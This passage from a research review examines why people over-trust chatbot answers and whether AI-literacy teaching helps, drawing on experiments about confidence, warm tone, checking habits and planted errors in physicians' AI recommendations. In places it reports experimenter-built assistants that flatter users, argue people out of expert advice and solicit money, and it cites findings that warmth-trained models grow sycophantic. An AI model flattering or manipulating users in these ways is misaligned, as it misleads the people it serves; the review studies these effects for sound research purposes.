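The table shows how the odds of reporting it varied with people's other answers, holding the rest constant. Participants rated each kind of confidence from 1 to 5.

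| Difference between participants or tasks | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| One point more confidence that AI could do the task | 50% lower |
| One point more confidence in doing the task without AI | 30% higher |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the AI's output | 36% higher |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on work | 68% higher |
| One standard deviation more trust in generative AI overall | No significant difference |

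People who were confident that the AI could do a particular task thought less critically about it, but their general trust in AI made no difference once the analysis accounted for this confidence.

The survey cannot show that participants were overconfident. Someone who has ChatGPT correct spelling, for example, can reasonably be confident without thinking hard. The data are also self-reported, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically. The analyst who wrongly believed that she caught nine errors out of ten would have reported that she thought critically and was highly confident in evaluating the output.

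Low effort may also be more a result of confidence than a cause of it. The two could reinforce each other, because a confident user who doesn't check finds no errors and so stays confident. 83 participants said they had not thought critically because they trusted the AI, but 44 mentioned a lack of time. One of them, a sales representative with a daily quota, may have accepted false statements without being overconfident.

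There is better evidence that receiving an answer makes people less thorough. In the second experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events such as a camping trip. For two of the four events, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had deleted three important steps. They included 18% of the deleted steps in their own plans, compared with 25% for the others. Seeing the plan also raised their confidence in the AI's information by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although the comparison group could only imagine what the AI would have written. Some of this increase was justified, because people who saw the incomplete plan still covered more of a model answer overall (56% compared with 44%).

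Readers' effort seems to affect overconfidence mainly by making misinformation easier or harder to detect, since people rarely find errors they don't look for. Effort also affects how much transparency helps, because a hedge or a link can expose an error only if the reader follows it up.

But people do not necessarily direct their effort at the answers that need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of these people, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these websites, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people visited them. Visiting more of these websites did not predict more right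 answers, though consulting other AI tools did. The participants seem to have checked answers out of habit, and their checks often failed to settle the question.

### Need for cognition and self-regulation

If checking is a habit, lasting traits may explain who does it. One such trait is "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with a higher need for cognition resisted the adviser slightly more. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, workers who tended to reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking, but reflecting on one's work is not the same as enjoying hard thinking. Neither result shows that such people's confidence matches their accuracy better.

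Self-regulation is the ability to organise oneself, persist and learn from one's mistakes. *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news release from the University of the Basque Country (EHU), describes a study of 404 education students. Students with clearer goals were more confident in AI answers, while perseverance and learning from mistakes were associated with less overconfidence. Lead researcher Héctor Galindo-Domínguez explains that students with clear goals use AI to reach them faster.

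The release mentions no comparison between people's confidence and the accuracy of the answers, so what it calls overconfidence may just be high confidence. Still, the results cast doubt on whether self-regulation as a whole protects people. For example, a student with a clear goal of finishing an essay may accept a chatbot's draft because of that goal.

Both traits probably affect overconfidence mainly by changing how strongly the three factors act, rather than by causing it directly. For instance, a persistent student is more likely to open a source, so transparency should help her more. To test this, researchers would need to give the same sources to people who score high and low on these traits and compare how much their judgments improve.

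### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

Seeing how confident an AI is can change people's confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and said how sure they were of each. The AI was a simple prediction model, not a chatbot. Its stated confidence averaged 80%, and it was right 80% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

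When participants worked with the AI, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's answers, so they could not copy them. Their average confidence still moved towards 80%. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, and when they worked alone again, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start.

Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests that its effect was not just to raise everyone's confidence. But very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a task. Every group saw the AI's confidence, so it is unclear how much people would have changed without seeing it.

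The AI reported its reliability accurately, but this could make people misjudge their own. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident in themselves but less confident than the AI. If they raised their confidence towards the AI's, they overestimated their own accuracy even more. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 70% to 75% confidence overestimates her accuracy by 11 percentage points instead of six.

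The same shift was more reasonable for decisions people made with the AI's advice. In the groups that could revise their predictions after seeing the AI's, average confidence in the final decision differed from the AI's by 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for the initial prediction. People's final decisions agreed with the AI 88% of the time, so they were probably right nearly as often as it was. Their mistake was to adopt some of the AI's confidence for predictions they made themselves.

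Half the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and when they worked alone again, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly smaller than at the start. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt and clear feedback.

This cause acts through transparency, in that the system makes people overconfident in themselves by disclosing its confidence. The Würzburg review would suggest the opposite, that hiding this information makes them overconfident. It is uncertain whether the same happens with chatbots, since they seldom state a percentage. In the Copilot experiment, for example, hedges did not lower people's confidence in their own final answers.

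The event-planning experiments also provide little evidence that a chatbot makes people more self-confident. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* concludes that advice increases self-confidence, but average self-confidence was the same whether or not people had seen GPT-4's plan. The conclusion is based on a weaker link between people's self-confidence ratings before and after the task when they had seen the plan (p = .042). Because the averages were equal, the weaker link means that people who began unsure ended up somewhat surer than they would have been without the plan, and people who began sure ended up somewhat less sure. The effect did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned alone.

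### When overrating oneself leads to underreliance

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. This seems to contradict the law-school experiments, in which people overestimated their scores but often copied GPT-4o's answers.

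The results are compatible if people compare their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the AI. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly and its users, working alone, answer 50% correctly.

| User | Confidence in her own answers | Confidence in the chatbot's answers | What she does when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates only herself | 80% | 70% | Keeps her own answer |
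| Overrates only the chatbot | 50% | 90% | Takes the chatbot's answer |
| Overrates both | 70% | 90% | Takes the chatbot's answer |

The user who overrates only herself rejects many of the chatbot's right answers. The user who overrates both herself and the chatbot still sees it as 20 points better than she is, so she behaves just like someone who judges both accurately. She is too sure of the result, but an observer could not tell this from her behaviour alone.

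People in the first law-school experiment resembled the user who overrates both the chatbot and their own ability. They overestimated GPT-4o's score by about four problems and, judging by the people who worked alone in the second experiment, their own unaided score by only about two. Overrating GPT-4o more than themselves would explain why so many followed it.

He and colleagues also tested a tutorial that gave people the right answers and explained their mistakes. Participants who had overestimated themselves then judged their performance more accurately and used the AI's advice better. Those who had underestimated themselves also judged their performance more accurately, but they used the advice worse and solved fewer problems, possibly because they now felt superior to the AI. Both changes fit the idea that self-confidence makes people reject advice. However, the tutorial also taught people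 about the problems and showed that the AI could be wrong, so self-confidence may not explain the whole effect.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who could revise their predictions. The less closely people's self-confidence matched their accuracy, the more of the AI's correct predictions they rejected (r = .34) and the fewer of its wrong ones they accepted (r = −.23). Self-confidence can therefore protect people from an AI's errors even when it is unjustified, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

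Self-confidence can act separately from the three Würzburg factors, because none of them concerns how people judge their unaided ability. But self-confidence does not always lead people to reject advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who felt more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer (p = .008). The researchers chose wrong answers that often appeared in search results, so these may have matched what people vaguely remembered.

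### Warm and flattering replies

Two experiments from May 2026, by the same three researchers, tested whether a warm tone makes people rely on a chatbot more. For *The Decision to Verify*, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite its neutral answers in a friendlier style. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer almost as much, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, rather than less able to spot errors. It did not significantly change how often they checked other sources, so less checking probably does not explain the increase in agreement. The evidence is weak, because warmth had no significant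 effect on accuracy or on agreement across all answers (p = .077).

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether an assistant's warmth affects a decision that has no right answer. In its fictional scenario, experts recommended that a city set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. The 407 participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and with some participants in each group it explained its arguments with analogies from their work or hobbies.

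The neutral assistant without personal analogies was the most persuasive. Warmth or personal analogies alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one without them. Warmth did not significantly affect how much people trusted the assistant or detectably change their decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

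Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have made the assistant seem intent on persuading, and that emojis may have made it seem less competent. In both experiments, people rated even the neutral chatbots as fairly warm, so the friendlier style may have added little. Neither experiment shows that warmth makes people overconfident, because one measured agreement and accuracy, and the other used a question with no right or wrong answer.

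The role of flattery is also unclear. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the persuasion strategy most strongly associated with success, but the warm chatbots combined praise with greetings and emojis, so the effect of praise cannot be isolated. These chatbots also praised only the user's question, and praise for the user's own answer might affect self-confidence more directly. Researchers could test this by varying only that praise and comparing users' confidence with their accuracy.

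Warmth might also increase overestimation by making chatbots less accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which training models to sound warm reduced their accuracy and made them more sycophantic, that is, more likely to agree with the user. Users whose confidence in a chatbot did not fall with its accuracy would overestimate it more.

Tone could help explain why people's confidence is too high, rather than just inaccurate. However, the results for warmth are too inconsistent to establish this, and they don't indicate that any effect of warmth comes from increased trust.

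Both experiments measured AI literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI, but their results differed. People who rated themselves higher did better on the factual questions when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier scenario, however, they were more likely to side with the assistant against the experts, even though they considered it less competent. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or followed it for strategic reasons. People who think they know AI well may therefore catch more of a chatbot's factual errors but still defer to it on questions where they have no fact to check.

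## Whether teaching AI literacy reduces overconfidence

If people believe false answers because they know too little about chatbots, lessons about chatbots should help. The case for teaching rests on four premises:

1. After the lesson, the user knows that chatbots state falsehoods as fluently as facts.
2. While using a chatbot, the user remembers this and checks the answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the check finds the error.
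4. The user then becomes less confident in wrong answers but not in right ones.

A lesson can teach people that chatbots state falsehoods and still protect few of them. Suppose 90 out of 100 users learn this, half of those 90 check a particular wrong answer, and 40% of the checks find the error. Only 18 users catch it, and some of them might have done so without the lesson. Showing that the lesson improved users' judgment also requires separate evidence, because someone who simply believes less of everything will accept fewer false answers too.

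### A short lesson for school students

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a brief lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text, with screenshots of real errors, about how ChatGPT predicts the next token, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

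All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from GPT-4o. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use each answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from four others. One puzzle gave the ages of four girls as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but GPT-4o's solution gave one girl's age as 6, so a careful reader could find the error without knowing anything about AI.

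| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Confidence in their own answers, out of 5 | 3.58 | 3.67 |

The increase in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the decrease in overreliance and the difference in confidence were not. Students who had read the lesson accepted 63% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, a gap of about 14 points, compared with 25 points for the other students. The lesson may therefore have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

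The sample is too small to show whether the lesson reduced overreliance. The 95% confidence intervals for the lesson's effect, calculated from the published averages, run from a 27-point decrease to a 13-point increase in overreliance, and from a 2-point to a 33-point increase in underreliance. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students averse to ChatGPT in general, because general aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But the interval is wide enough that overreliance may have fallen. Only 10 of the 72 schools they invited took part. They also excluded five students for reading the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which removed inattentive readers from the taught group only.

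The experiment also suggests which premises may be false. Students who read the lesson felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits. They may already have known that it makes mistakes. The lesson did not make them spend longer on their decisions, which averaged about 1.6 minutes in both groups.

When students rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, they chose the correct alternative in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Students who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong answers (r = −.41) but also to reject more right ones (r = .35), so they seemed more doubtful in general.

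This kind of doubt does more harm as models improve. In the experiment, where half of the answers were right, students correctly decided whether to use an answer 57% of the time with the lesson and 63% without it. If students behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly 62% of the time with the lesson and 77% without it.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

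Longer training might work better than a four-minute text. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

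The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9% across six cases, and those who received flawed recommendations on three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians may never have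 seen the errors.

According to the trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, the planted errors were subtle but "should be identifiable by trained doctors". The physicians therefore presumably had the medical knowledge to find them. They may not have examined the recommendations closely, or may have done so and found them convincing.

The trial shows that a chatbot's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Without training, physicians might have lost 28 points instead of 14, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, researchers would need to give sound and flawed recommendations to both trained and untrained physicians and compare the losses. Another 2025 trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same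 limitation, since all 60 participants had been trained.

A later trial tested giving physicians information about the AI's accuracy, which training may have left out. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) showed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations to 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

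The group shown the benchmark figure and the case ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians who had learned to evaluate AI output critically still did better when directed to the doubtful cases. Because the group saw the figure and the ratings together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

### Lessons that changed behaviour

Some of the first encouraging results came from lessons about predictive models, not chatbots. Puppart and Aru report that Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning people that a model does worse on data unlike its training data reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin later studied machine learning lessons for people without a technical background (*Exploring the Effects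 of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022).

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. The 2021 warning identified which outputs people should doubt, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge cannot easily tell how much of its training text was about that bridge. A chatbot can also generate arguments for its answer.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* provides better evidence about chatbots. At a French middle school, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop and 40 from other classes did not. The workshop explained how language models write and why they make mistakes. Participants also worked in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, sent it, evaluated the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

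Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
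| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large (d = 0.80) and supports the premise that people remember a lesson and act on it, at least for two days. The workshop may also have helped pupils tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. Pupils who had attended it rejected more of the incomplete prompts without rejecting significantly more of the complete ones, and their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = .012). However, a combined measure of this ability did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .150).

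The workshop also seems to have taught pupils how to act on their doubts. When pupils who had not attended it replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower than when they accepted one. There was no such drop among pupils who had attended.

This is the only 2026 teaching study described here that had an untaught comparison group, recorded behaviour and tested pupils after a delay. But the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less motivated than those who took it. Pupils could also notice that a prompt was incomplete by comparing it with the exercise, but this check would not help them spot an invented date in reply to a perfect prompt. The workshop did not cover checking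 facts against outside sources, and the researchers did not compare pupils' confidence in their final answers with their scores.

### Resistance without discrimination

A lesson can make people more resistant to a chatbot without making them better at judging it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 US adults either to play the part of a language model for about 15 minutes or to watch a video on the history of AI. Those playing the model picked the next token in a sentence, imitated model answers, and then chose between responses to earn a reward, as a model does in training.

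Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no stated purpose, and one recommended hotels. Participants who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group (p = .045). For example, if half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would have been.

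Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have built a general resistance to persuasion. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This could be a sign of discernment, but the comparison includes only people the chatbots had persuaded, and the money was imaginary. None of the situations had a right answer to compare confidence with, and the test came immediately after the lesson.

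It is also unclear why the role-play worked. It raised self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70 relative to the comparison group, but neither self-rated literacy nor trust in AI explained the effect on persuasion. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. In the French study, too, pupils' behaviour differed more clearly than their answers to questionnaires about AI. Self-ratings therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether a lesson has worked.

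### Children who built their own chatbots

This affects how much weight to give the results of *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). In the study's workshops, 115 children and teenagers built chatbots by writing rules and setting sliders for traits such as confidence and transparency. The confidence slider changed how sure the chatbot sounded, while a separate bar showed the model's confidence in its answer, so pupils could see that a chatbot can sound certain without being reliable. They could also have a second model check the facts in a reply.

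Without telling the pupils, the researchers used a program that rewrote the chatbot's replies to be false but still fluent when a pupil's instructions were vague or inconsistent. After the workshops, middle and high school pupils reported greater awareness of hallucinations and more confidence in their ability to build trustworthy chatbots (both p < .001).

The study had no comparison group and did not test whether pupils accepted fewer false answers afterwards. The planted errors stopped once the instructions were clear enough, which may have misled pupils into thinking that a well-instructed chatbot does not hallucinate.

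Some pupils also understood trustworthiness in a way that would not protect them from overconfidence. Of the 34 chatbots that middle school pupils built for hobbies, ten deliberately gave wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who built such a chatbot called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". Younger pupils also made their chatbots sound more confident than high school pupils did. Building a chatbot shows pupils that someone chose how certain it sounds, but they may still need to learn that sounding certain is not evidence that its answers are right.

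### Facts, practice and habits of checking

A fact such as "chatbots invent things" does not show people which answers to doubt, and neither does a general warning or a call to be sceptical. Puppart and Aru's text consisted largely of such facts. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

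More specific facts can show learners what to check, such as references to obscure papers, but teachers have to update them as models change.

Practice at finding errors can produce general distrust. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people practised finding the errors of a predictive model, and afterwards they relied on it less overall instead of more selectively. The choice of examples may partly explain such results. If half of the answers in an exercise are wrong, learners may expect a chatbot that is right 90% of the time to be right only half the time. A realistic error rate would avoid this problem, but 20 examples would then contain only two errors to find.

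Practice that shows people their own mistakes also has mixed effects. The tutorial that He and colleagues tested helped some participants and harmed others, and made no significant difference to reliance or performance overall.

Habits of checking are more likely to improve discrimination, because the result of a check depends on whether the answer is true. When a user looks up a court case that a chatbot has cited, for example, her confidence can rise if the answer is true and fall if it is false. The French workshop came closest to teaching such a habit, although pupils mostly learned to question the chatbot itself, whose replies may defend the error. The workshop also combined facts with practice, so its results cannot show which of the two made the difference.

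Even learners with a good habit of checking are limited by the effort it takes and by what they know about the subject. A general lesson on AI cannot teach a pupil to recognise a false claim about the French Revolution. A history teacher could teach both the habit and the knowledge it requires by having the class compare a chatbot's account with original documents. None of these studies tested such lessons.

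Many existing school activities on machine learning are shallow. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite a review of 126 such activities. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, pupils only pressed buttons or used a finished model. Haritz and colleagues argue that schools should make well-calibrated trust an explicit goal, and that pupils should use a system, modify it, create their own and explain how it works. They have not tested how this teaching framework affects trust.

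### Confidence in one's own judgement after a lesson

A lesson could also make people overconfident in their ability to judge answers. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely (3.42 out of 4, compared with 2.77), yet they accepted almost half of its wrong answers. In the law-school experiments, people who rated their AI knowledge highly were no better at judging their own work.

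The risk that a lesson makes people overconfident may depend on what they already know. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can learn from a single lesson that it may invent them. The same lesson teaches little to people who already know this, but it may make them feel better protected.

Researchers could measure overconfidence before and after a lesson by asking people how many of ten planted errors they expect to catch, then counting how many they do catch. Suppose a learner's estimate rises from four to eight, while the number she catches rises from three to four. The lesson has made her better at finding errors, but she now overestimates her ability by four errors instead of one.
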